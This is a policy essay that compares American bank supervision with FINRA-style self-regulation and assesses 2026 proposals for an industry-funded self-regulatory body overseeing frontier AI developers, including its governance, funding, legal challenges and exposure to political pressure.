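The United States supervises banks and brokers in quite different ways. Government examiners work inside the large banks, read their private records and grade their managers. Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers, answer to FINRA, a private body that the SEC supervises. People who want to regulate AI like finance usually have FINRA in mind, partly because it seems to limit officials' direct involvement. Bank supervision better shows what officials can do when they work inside the companies they oversee.

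### Examiners inside the bank

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, licenses and examines national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examine most of the others along with state regulators. The largest banks have examiners permanently on site. According to The New York Times, about 110 worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none were in the investment office whose London traders lost more than $6 billion that year.

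Examiners read a bank's loan files, check its own estimates of what it could lose, and question its managers. They then grade the bank from 1, the best, to 5 on six things: its capital, the quality of its loans, its management, its earnings, its access to cash, and how badly a change in interest rates or prices would hurt it. They also give it an overall grade and a list of problems to fix. A poor grade can stop a bank from buying a competitor or opening branches. If the managers don't fix the problems, the examiners' agency can fine the bank, remove executives or restrict its business. After Wells Fargo's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank in 2018 not to grow beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets, and kept the limit in place until June 2025.

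The Wells Fargo order was public, but most supervision is secret. A bank may not publish its grade or the examiners' findings, even to complain about them. Banks can appeal inside the agency, but they rarely do, presumably because the same examiners will be back next year. The secrecy makes sense for banks, because news of a 4 could lead depositors to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. That reason hardly applies to AI developers, since a bad safety grade might drive away some customers but wouldn't empty a company's accounts in a weekend. An AI examiner would still need to keep jailbreaks and trade secrets confidential, but that justifies much less secrecy than banks have.

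Bank supervisors have three of the five forms of government control. They have privileged access, can veto some business decisions, and can exert a great deal of informal pressure.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation meant to cut fraudsters off from the banks they need to take money from people's accounts. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. Some of the targets deserved the scrutiny. Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million in 2014 to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud while letting a payment company move about $2.4 billion through its accounts.

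The trouble came from a list the FDIC had published in 2011 of some 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high-risk activity. The list included Ponzi schemes, but also sellers of guns, fireworks and pornography, and payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans until the borrower's next wage. Most of these businesses are legal in most states. With subpoenas going out, a banker who read the list could easily conclude that it was safest to drop all of them.

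An examiner can lead a bank to drop a customer without ordering it to. For example, an examiner asks why the bank has a payday lender as a customer. The banker knows the same examiner will soon grade the bank's management. If the account earns the bank $2,000 a year, it isn't worth a week of argument, so the banker closes it. The lender gets a short letter that gives no reasons, and it can't see the examination report.

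The regulators have a fair defence. Congress requires banks to look for money laundering and forbids them to tell customers when they have reported something suspicious, so a bank may close an account for a sound reason and be unable to explain it. Banks also choose to drop some customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. In 2015 the Justice Department's ethics office concluded that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders, and the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency, which had already withdrawn the list, had played only a small part in the operation.

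But the inspector general reported a worse case in 2016, in which FDIC officials pushed three banks to give up refund anticipation loans (legal advances on a customer's tax refund). The officials had issued no public guidance against the loans and had little evidence from examinations that the loans had done harm. If the agency had proposed a rule, the banks could have commented on it and then sued.

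The Justice Department ended Choke Point in 2017, but the argument returned with cryptocurrency. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent letters to about two dozen banks asking them to pause or hold off on crypto business. The letters became public only after the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them. Officials again had reason to worry, because Silvergate and Signature, two banks with many crypto customers, collapsed in March 2023. But a bank that waited months for an answer to its questions had no decision to appeal.

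In August 2025 President Trump reversed this pressure. He ordered regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics or religion. Dropping such a vague ground was sensible, but the order also gave examiners a new reason to question a bank's choice of customers. For example, a bank that had been wary of keeping a gun shop as a customer might now be afraid to drop it.

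A frontier AI developer with resident examiners would be in a similar position. If an official informally asked why it sold access to a particular newspaper, law firm or foreign charity, the developer would have to weigh that customer's fees against the risk of a lower safety grade.

### NRA v. Vullo

The Supreme Court limited this kind of pressure in May 2024. The case began after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, was already investigating insurance policies, some of them illegal under state law, that the National Rifle Association (NRA) promoted to its members. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging banks and insurers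 to consider how dealing with the NRA could hurt their reputations.

In a unanimous opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the Court held that the NRA could sue. An official may criticize an advocacy group, try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, and enforce insurance law against those companies. But she may not threaten the companies, or offer them leniency, to punish the group for its views. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

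The ruling offers limited protection. It covers only pressure aimed at speech, so a payday lender or a crypto company that has lost its account would need a different legal theory. A plaintiff also has to prove the pressure. The NRA could quote Vullo's published letters and her formal settlements with insurers, but a remark in a confidential examination leaves much less evidence. Even the NRA didn't get damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed its claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know that she was breaking it.

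For AI, Congress could address the evidence problem fairly easily by requiring examiners to put any concern about a customer in writing, cite the rule behind it, and let the customer see the document unless a judge agreed to keep it secret. This would not stop a determined official, but it would give the court in the next case a written record to review.

### FINRA's members, money and board

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. It was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, which dates from 1939, merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an AI lobbyist's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. FINRA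 now has more than 3,200 member firms.

The government neither funds FINRA nor chooses its leaders. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's and comes from fees on the industry, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas also says that the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. Member firms elect seven of the others, with three seats for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large firms, so that the large firms can't take all seven.

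| | Large banks | Brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Government examiners | FINRA staff |
| Main source of money | Mostly fees and premiums from banks | Fees from brokers |
| Author of the rules | Federal agencies | FINRA, with SEC approval |
| Publicity | Grades stay secret | FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions |
| First appeal | Inside the agency | A council inside FINRA, then the SEC |

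FINRA is unusual because it is a private company whose rules can end somebody's career. Its industry funding is not unusual, since banks also pay for much of their own supervision.

### A rule about elderly customers

In October 2015 FINRA published a draft rule on the financial abuse of old people. A broker who suspected that someone was cheating a customer aged 65 or over would be able to delay a payment from the account for a few weeks while the firm investigated. Without such a rule, a broker who delayed the payment might have been disciplined for disobeying the customer.

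FINRA collected comments, revised the draft, and sent it to the SEC in October 2016. The SEC published it for a second round of comments. The SEC must approve a proposal that is consistent with securities law and reject one that isn't, and if it misses the final deadline, the proposal counts as approved. After FINRA made further changes, the SEC approved the rule in February 2017. It took effect a year later, to give firms time to prepare.

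The whole process took about 28 months, although the SEC needed less than four of them. Thomas says a major revision often takes a few months, which is right for the SEC's part but leaves out the time before and after. FINRA's small changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body would want to use this fast track for most of its testing rules, so it would matter a great deal who decided which changes were small.

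The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative. It seldom needs to, because FINRA knows it can.

### The case of Eric Smith

In *Smith v. SEC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit reviewed a case that had passed through every stage of broker discipline. Eric Smith ran a financial company in Michigan that owned a small brokerage, which was a member of FINRA. Smith never registered himself, saying that he didn't manage the brokerage's securities business, but between 2010 and 2015 he directed three bond sales, wrote the documents for them, and personally raised $130,000 from four investors. The documents for the last sale contained false or misleading statements about the company's finances.

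1. FINRA staff discovered this through a routine examination and complaints from investors.
2. FINRA's enforcement department filed charges, and FINRA's own adjudicators found against him on all of them. They ordered him to repay the $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm.
3. Smith appealed to the SEC, which upheld the decision in August 2024.
4. He then went to a federal appeals court, which defers to the SEC on the facts but not on the law, much as it would with the NRC. It ruled against him in March 2026.

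If Smith still refuses to pay, FINRA can't take him to court. Only the SEC can do that.

Smith had three chances to be heard, but the last ruling came more than ten years after the misconduct. The delay did little harm to honest investors for most of that time, because they could buy other bonds. With a frontier model, it would matter very much whether the company could keep selling it during the appeal.

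Smith argued that FINRA, a private body, could not discipline him because he had never joined it. The Sixth Circuit answered that Congress had given FINRA power over anyone who controls a member firm. The court also thought Smith might well have been entitled to a jury, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the SEC must go before a jury to fine someone for fraud, and his case looked much the same. But he had not raised the point with the SEC, so the court could not rule on it. Elder reports in *Sixth Circuit Upholds FINRA Jurisdiction Over Unregistered Broker-Dealer Controllers* that the court amended its opinion that June and left the sanctions in place.

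### The private nondelegation doctrine

The US Constitution gives the government's powers to Congress, the president and the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, they can't hand those powers to a private body. A private body may help only under a government agency's authority. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) traces the modern doctrine to a 1940 coal case. Boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld the system because the commission made the final decision on prices.

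Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, challenged FINRA's structure. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged its customers unreasonable fees, including one of $5,000 a month, and ordered it to stop. FINRA then accused Alpine of ignoring the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the merits of the case. A brokerage can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so Alpine might have closed before the SEC ruled.

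In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to win on this point and barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision. One judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. According to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), the Justice Department had called it an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won the relief it most needed. FINRA changed its rules on expulsion. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that a trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit in April 2026 but said that its claim to a jury trial belonged in an appeals court.

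In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety in horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modelled the system on securities law but left out the power to rewrite the private authority's rules, so the FTC could only approve or reject them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down for that reason, and Congress added the missing power within weeks.

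That settled the argument about rules but not the one about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, search their stables and punish them, and the FTC reviews its decisions only afterwards. The Sixth Circuit accepted this in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* in December 2025 because the FTC can regulate how the authority investigates and can decide any appeal afresh. The Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in June 2026, and in August the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

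The Justice Department's brief argues that the authority's fines are, in effect, only recommendations. If the authority watches a race video and fines a jockey for whipping a horse too often, an FTC judge can watch the same video and reach a different decision. This is a good defence of fines that can wait for an appeal, but it is less convincing for searches and subpoenas, because a later ruling can't undo a search. An AI body would need to examine a company's models and internal messages long before any agency had a decision to review, so the Fifth Circuit's view is a greater threat to it than the ruling on Alpine.

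### Private enough and public enough

The safest way to satisfy the doctrine is to give the agency more control, which weakens the case for having a private body. The Cato Institute describes how government control grew in finance. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After repeated failures by the exchanges, Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and punishments in 1975. Cato's writer accepts that some of this was justified but thinks the government would gain more control over an AI version in the same way.

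FINRA answered Smith's nondelegation claim by conceding that it acts only as a subordinate aid to the SEC, and he dropped the claim. But the concession exposed FINRA to another constitutional challenge, because the judges reasoned that if the SEC is really imposing the punishment, a defendant probably has the same right to a jury as in any other SEC case.

A third challenge concerns who hires the staff. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers who wield significant federal power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's staff wield such power without being properly appointed, so neither FINRA nor an AI copy of it can be lawful. Howell rejected the argument in Alpine's case because she considered FINRA a private entity, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional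 Challenge to FINRA Authority*, so Morgan's conclusion is not the law today. But he has found a real weakness, because an SRO must be private enough to hire its own staff while holding enough public authority to punish its members.

An SRO offers less protection against government control of AI than it first appears to. It can have its own money, staff and technical judgement, but the final say belongs to a supervising agency whose leaders the president can probably now fire, as at the NRC. An official who wanted to block a model would have to overrule a private body of experts in public, which is a useful obstacle, but the official could still do it.

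### Fraud and capture among brokers

The best-documented case of capture in broker regulation involved dealers on the Nasdaq exchange, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar in the early 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. For those shares, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them lost at least $250 to the gap instead of $125.

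The dealers were members of the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, and had a lot of influence over it. The NASD had missed or ignored the problem, which outside academics found in public data. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, and the NASD had to strengthen its enforcement and give outsiders more say. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle with investors.

Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme until December 2008, had been on the NASD's board. The NASD and its successor, FINRA, regularly examined his brokerage without discovering the fraud, which he ran through a separate advisory business that they did not regulate. The SEC also missed it. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never checked with an outside party whether his trades had taken place. The NASD also had credible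 warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about a $7 billion fraud run by Allen Stanford, a Texan banker.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's records to study financial advisers across the United States. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and a third of those had more than one offence. Roughly half lost their jobs afterwards, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA lets many offenders carry on. But its records are public, unlike banks' grades, and without them the economists could not have done the study and investors could not look up a broker.

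### Bank supervisors before 2008

Public examiners also failed, sometimes on a larger scale. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 after years of reckless mortgage lending. A Senate investigation found that its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there since 2004 but had taken almost no formal action until 2008. The examiners' superiors didn't want to confront a bank that supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue and could switch to another regulator. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

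That percentage should worry anyone designing an AI regulator, because if six frontier developers shared the regulator's costs equally, each would pay about 17%. A law could at least make the fees compulsory and prevent developers from switching to another regulator.

From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, under a voluntary programme. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt, two had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks, and the other two had applied to become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work" when he closed the programme. He had an interest in blaming its design rather than his staff, but the banks' freedom to leave had not helped.

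Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they grade the same bank. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a grade. State officials seem to have been softer on banks that mattered to the local economy. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) found that banks that got more attention from the Federal Reserve had safer loans and steadier earnings than similar banks that got less, and grew no more slowly. Supervision seems to work, but how well depends a good deal on what the supervisor stands to lose. Problems can also still go unfixed after examiners find them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its examiners.

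The 2008 crisis also gave the US government more control over banks than any examiner had sought. On October 13, the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and told them to accept $125 billion of public money in return for shares. Some didn't want the money, but his notes for the meeting included the warning that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". All nine signed that day. The shares carried almost no votes, and most of the banks bought them back within about a year. Until they did, the government was a part-owner of companies it had previously only supervised.

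## Proposals for an industry-funded AI regulator under federal supervision

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI developers, modelled on FINRA. By the end of July, Google had published its own version, the head of Google DeepMind was lobbying for another, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a plan inside the administration. The idea attracts people who want binding safety rules but don't want a president to decide which models the public may use. The private nondelegation doctrine would still require a government agency to have the final say, so a private board could slow officials down but not replace them.

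### From a student's article to a stalled order

Thomas argued that competition would keep AI developers compromising on safety unless somebody held them all to the same standard. Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were moving ahead quickly. Antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on a common standard among themselves. In the first version of Thomas's proposal, Congress would turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organization (SRO), with a board seat for each member company and funding from the developers.

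In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called instead for a stronger CAISI as the main federal safety body. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the FINRA model and proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, private auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework and report confidentially to the FARO. Developers would also have to attest that they had followed their frameworks before launching a substantially new model. Tests against common standards would come later. Until those standards existed, a developer with a weak framework could easily pass the audits, so Google's plan would do little about the competition that worried Thomas.

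In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called on July 14 for a standards body that would test AI models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he had spent months briefing the administration and rival developers, and wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI* (2026) reports that even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation.

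Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported on Bessent's plan for an independent AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Claims Journal's version of the report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said it was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but that it had gone no further. Trump does not appear to have signed one since.

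Congress has been considering other designs. The House's draft *Frontier Act* (2026) relies on independent verification organizations. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government itself block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards, in a letter published by ARI (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that also favour federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The SRO therefore seems to have less support in Congress than among technology executives.

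### Thomas's design

Thomas (2026) filled in many of the missing details on July 30 in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Any American company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join the self-regulatory organization. Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold. The supervising agency, rather than the organization, would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The agency could also require a company to join if it had plainly organized its business to avoid the rules.

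In April, Thomas wanted one board seat for each company. He now thinks member companies should elect a smaller group of industry governors, so that no company can be sure of its own vote. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, and only the board could remove a governor. Hassabis hopes the board will include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Thomas thinks the job needs judgement and a willingness to challenge managers more than academic distinction. He is probably right, since the staff would design the tests and the board would mostly approve rules and settle disputes.

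An SRO left alone might write one set of rules that met the law's minimum requirements and then stop. Thomas therefore wants the agency to be able to request a rule on a specific subject by a deadline, and to write its own if the SRO's rule is inadequate. The US government already makes such requests for the power grid. In April 2013, attackers shot at an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers. In March 2014, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave the grid's SRO 90 days to propose a standard for protecting such sites. The SRO met the deadline, and the commission approved the standard that November. The process took eight months, which is quick for a federal rule, but AI developers can release several new models in that time.

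The SRO would enforce its rules mainly through examinations. Its staff would audit how a developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Every covered model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's employees would use it. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle with the staff, then appeal to the board, the supervising agency and finally a federal court.

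Thomas also wants developers to appoint safety officers who sign off on the tests, perhaps under a personal licence from the SRO. The officers would form a committee with direct access to the board. An officer who could lose a licence for signing a false report would have good reason to refuse a manager's request to sign one, and could take the licence to another employer.

### A levy on computing

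The SRO would need a good deal of money because Thomas expects its best engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. He originally wanted developers to pay fees, but in July he proposed a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate. If American data centres sold $200 billion of AI computing in a year, for example, a levy of 0.2% would raise

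0.2% × $200 billion = $400 million,

or enough for 400 such engineers, if the SRO spent nothing on computers.

The levy would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer than fees from a handful of companies would. Users of foreign and open-weight models would also contribute whenever those models ran on American machines. The funding would not be fully separate from developers, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and develop models. But because they couldn't withhold payment, they would have much less influence over the SRO than if they could.

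### Foreign and open-weight models

Thomas would make foreign developers follow the SRO's rules without giving them a vote. He thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and foreigners could not get the security clearances needed for some of the tests. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified the version sold in the United States. This would control business use fairly well, because businesses mostly buy AI through such companies, but a determined individual could still reach the model abroad.

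The supervising agency would regulate open-weight models under its own rules, testing them at public expense and keeping a register of those that passed. A company that wanted to deploy one would have to attest that it had not weakened the safeguards. Developers that give their models away would not have to pay for American tests, but officials would decide directly which open models American businesses could use. The private board, which Thomas values for its independence, would have no part in the decision. The attestation would also do little to stop criminals, who can run the weights on their own computers.

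### How Hassabis's version differs

Thomas and Hassabis both start from FINRA, but their plans divide power quite differently.

| | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose models reach certain scores on benchmarks | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Who sets the threshold | The standards body | The supervising agency |
| When tests become compulsory | Once the tests have proved effective and robust | When Congress passes the law |
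| Who can stop a release | The standards body, once its tests are compulsory | The SRO, subject to appeal |

Benchmarks indicate danger better than the amount of computing used in training, but Hassabis would let a body with industry representatives on its board decide which companies it regulates. He says non-frontier models would be exempt and the "Frontier Lab" label would carry prestige. The label would also bring compliance costs, so established companies could use it to burden a new rival, or keep one of their own products just below the threshold.

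At first, developers would share a model voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to be compulsory, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a nonprofit safety laboratory, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Fortune that there must be a clear plan for moving to a mandatory system. Without one, a company could cooperate with the easy tests and then argue that the harder ones were not ready.

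Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. Rival companies that agreed to delay their products would normally risk an antitrust case, so they would need an exemption from Congress. A slowdown might prevent a disaster, but it would also tend to keep whoever was already ahead in the lead, which is a strong argument for letting someone other than the leading developers decide whether to slow down.

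### Independence from the president

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of almost any agency that might supervise an AI SRO. Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another. In his design, independence comes from the SRO's board, whose members the president cannot remove.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Google names as one of its models, shows how that protection could fail. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. It is legally a private nonprofit corporation funded by industry fees. The SEC appoints its members and at first could remove them only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that this gave the president too little control, and since then the SEC has been able to remove members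 at will. The SEC dismissed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025 at the request of the SEC's new head.

The Court treated the PCAOB as part of the government for constitutional purposes, partly because the government appoints its members, and contrasted it with ordinary SROs. Thomas's board would be safer from this treatment because it would choose its own new members. But no board would exist to choose the first independent governors, so Thomas suggests that Congress, or a committee including politicians and the supervising agency, could choose them. The more the government does to choose the governors, the more easily a court could treat them as officials whom the president must be able to remove.

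A hostile administration could also change the board without removing anyone. Suppose the board has five industry governors and seven independent ones. Under Thomas's rules, a new independent governor needs the support of a majority of each group, so three industry governors could block any candidate. The agency could also veto anyone the board chose. If three independent seats became vacant and stayed empty, industry governors would outnumber independent ones five to four. Congress could prevent most of this by letting governors stay until their successors take office, but Thomas doesn't mention such a rule.

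Even a guaranteed independent majority on the regulator's board may not last if the supervisor can remove the guarantee. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the blog Bureaucracy Times, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold most of its board seats. If the report is right, the SEC could undo on its own a safeguard that followed its 1996 action against FINRA's predecessor. To prevent this, the law creating an AI regulator would itself need to require an independent majority.

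### What a hostile administration could do

Thomas leaves the supervising agency with many powers. He needs some of them to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine and others to stop the self-regulatory organization (SRO) from protecting its members. A president could also use any of them to punish one developer or help another.

| Agency's power | Possible abuse | Safeguard in Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|
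| Approve, return or edit the SRO's rules | Reject any rule that would inconvenience a friendly company | Written reasons and court review |
| Write a rule if the SRO fails to act | Demand rules about a model's political answers | Limits on subject matter, public comment and court review |
| Approve the budget | Leave the SRO too few staff to test models on time | Minimum rate for the levy |
| Veto board candidates | Keep independent seats empty | The agency can't choose the replacement |
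| Hear appeals | Delay a critic's appeal or reverse a sound refusal | Appeal to a federal court |
| Enforce rules directly | Bring cases only against companies it dislikes | Court review |
| Set the threshold and designate companies | Designate a small company that has annoyed the White House | Advice from the SRO |
| Examine and punish the SRO | Investigate it until good staff leave | None specified |

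Thomas's design would make it much harder to block a model unfairly than it was in June 2026. If the SRO had passed a model, officials who wanted to stop it would need a rule that it had broken. To create one, they would have to act in public, stay within the subjects Congress had listed and defend their reasons in court. The Commerce Department did none of this before Anthropic had to close Fable 5. The protection would depend on Congress also limiting the export-control power, because a president could otherwise ignore the SRO.

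The public would have less protection against officials who wanted to approve a dangerous model. If the SRO refused a model, an agency led by the company's friends might reverse the decision on appeal, and the SRO might be unable to challenge the reversal in court. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA's predecessor could not challenge an SEC decision overturning one of its disciplinary rulings, because its position was like that of a lower court. Congress could give the SRO, or members of the public who would be at risk, the right to appeal against an approval.

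Security clearances are another source of control, which Thomas does not count among the agency's powers. Some tests of hacking and biological abilities would involve classified information, so the SRO's staff would need clearances, which the executive branch grants and can revoke. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended the clearances of people at the company where Krebs worked. Judges seldom overrule such decisions. A president could do the same to the SRO's testers without removing any of its governors, and the SRO could then no longer test any model's most sensitive abilities.

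### Choosing the supervisor

The agency that supervises the SRO would also have its own loyalties and expertise. The SEC has supervised SROs for decades, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. He thinks a new agency would be the cleanest solution but the hardest to get through Congress. He would build the supervisor around the part of CAISI that tests models, keep it in the Commerce Department, and separate it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards but doesn't regulate.

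CAISI's first months as a prominent tester of frontier models were discouraging. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. This supports Thomas's view that any supervisor will be political, but it also makes it risky to give CAISI the final say over Anthropic's models. Thomas accepts that Commerce tends to promote industry's interests, but says that any agency will now follow the party in power. That may be true of an agency's leaders, but officials who spend their careers helping exporters may still judge a major export more leniently than safety inspectors would.

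An SRO would have little point if an ordinary agency could do the work as well. Thomas admits that Congress could let a regulator collect industry fees, hire outside the civil-service pay scale and make rules quickly, but says it has never given one agency all these advantages. He overstates the contrast a little, since federal bank supervisors are already funded by fees and premiums from banks and pay more than most agencies. But none of them pays engineers $1 million a year, and Congress would probably refuse to allow it at a government agency. The case for a private body therefore depends heavily on whether hiring good testers requires salaries that high.

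### The hacking model before the board

The company whose model can break into banks and hospitals would belong to the self-regulatory organization (SRO), and its employees could not use the model until it had passed the tests. If the testers got past the model's safeguards in two days, the SRO's staff would probably let the company choose between improving the safeguards and selling access only to security teams the company had checked, because Thomas prefers remediation to punishment.

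If the company refused, the board would hear its appeal. Rivals that would gain from a delay would have helped elect the board's industry governors. Thomas relies on this kind of self-interest to get the rules enforced, since some company will always benefit from scrutiny of another. But the same self-interest gives the company a reason to distrust any refusal by the board. It would be fairer to let only the independent governors decide cases about a single model.

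The company's next appeal would go to the supervising agency. An official who wanted only the intelligence services to use the model could delay the appeal for months, and Thomas proposes no deadline. The Cato Institute (2026) suggests that Congress set a deadline in advance and decide whether a company may sell a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. For a model that can hack hospitals, the safest temporary arrangement would be to limit access to vetted security teams.

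Hospitals could comment on the SRO's general rules, but Thomas gives them no clear right to take part in a dispute over one model. People who live near a proposed reactor have more of a say. An AI law could let affected organizations submit evidence while keeping the details of any jailbreak secret.

If the company later released a public version and someone found a jailbreak, who could suspend that version would matter a great deal. In his April article, Thomas gave that power to the SRO, with the agency as a backstop. In July, he expected the SRO to handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the agency to save its resources for suspensions and large fines. The change fits the recent court rulings on FINRA, but it would again put a federal official in charge of the most urgent decision. Unlike in June, the official would at least have to show that the company had broken a rule.

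### Capture by a dozen companies

FINRA has thousands of member firms, whereas an AI SRO might have about a dozen, several of them among the richest companies in the world. Critics expect such a body to serve its members, and FINRA's record gives this view some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. Kahn cites a consulting firm, SLCG, which found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG is not neutral, because it advises law firms in securities disputes, but it based its count on public records.

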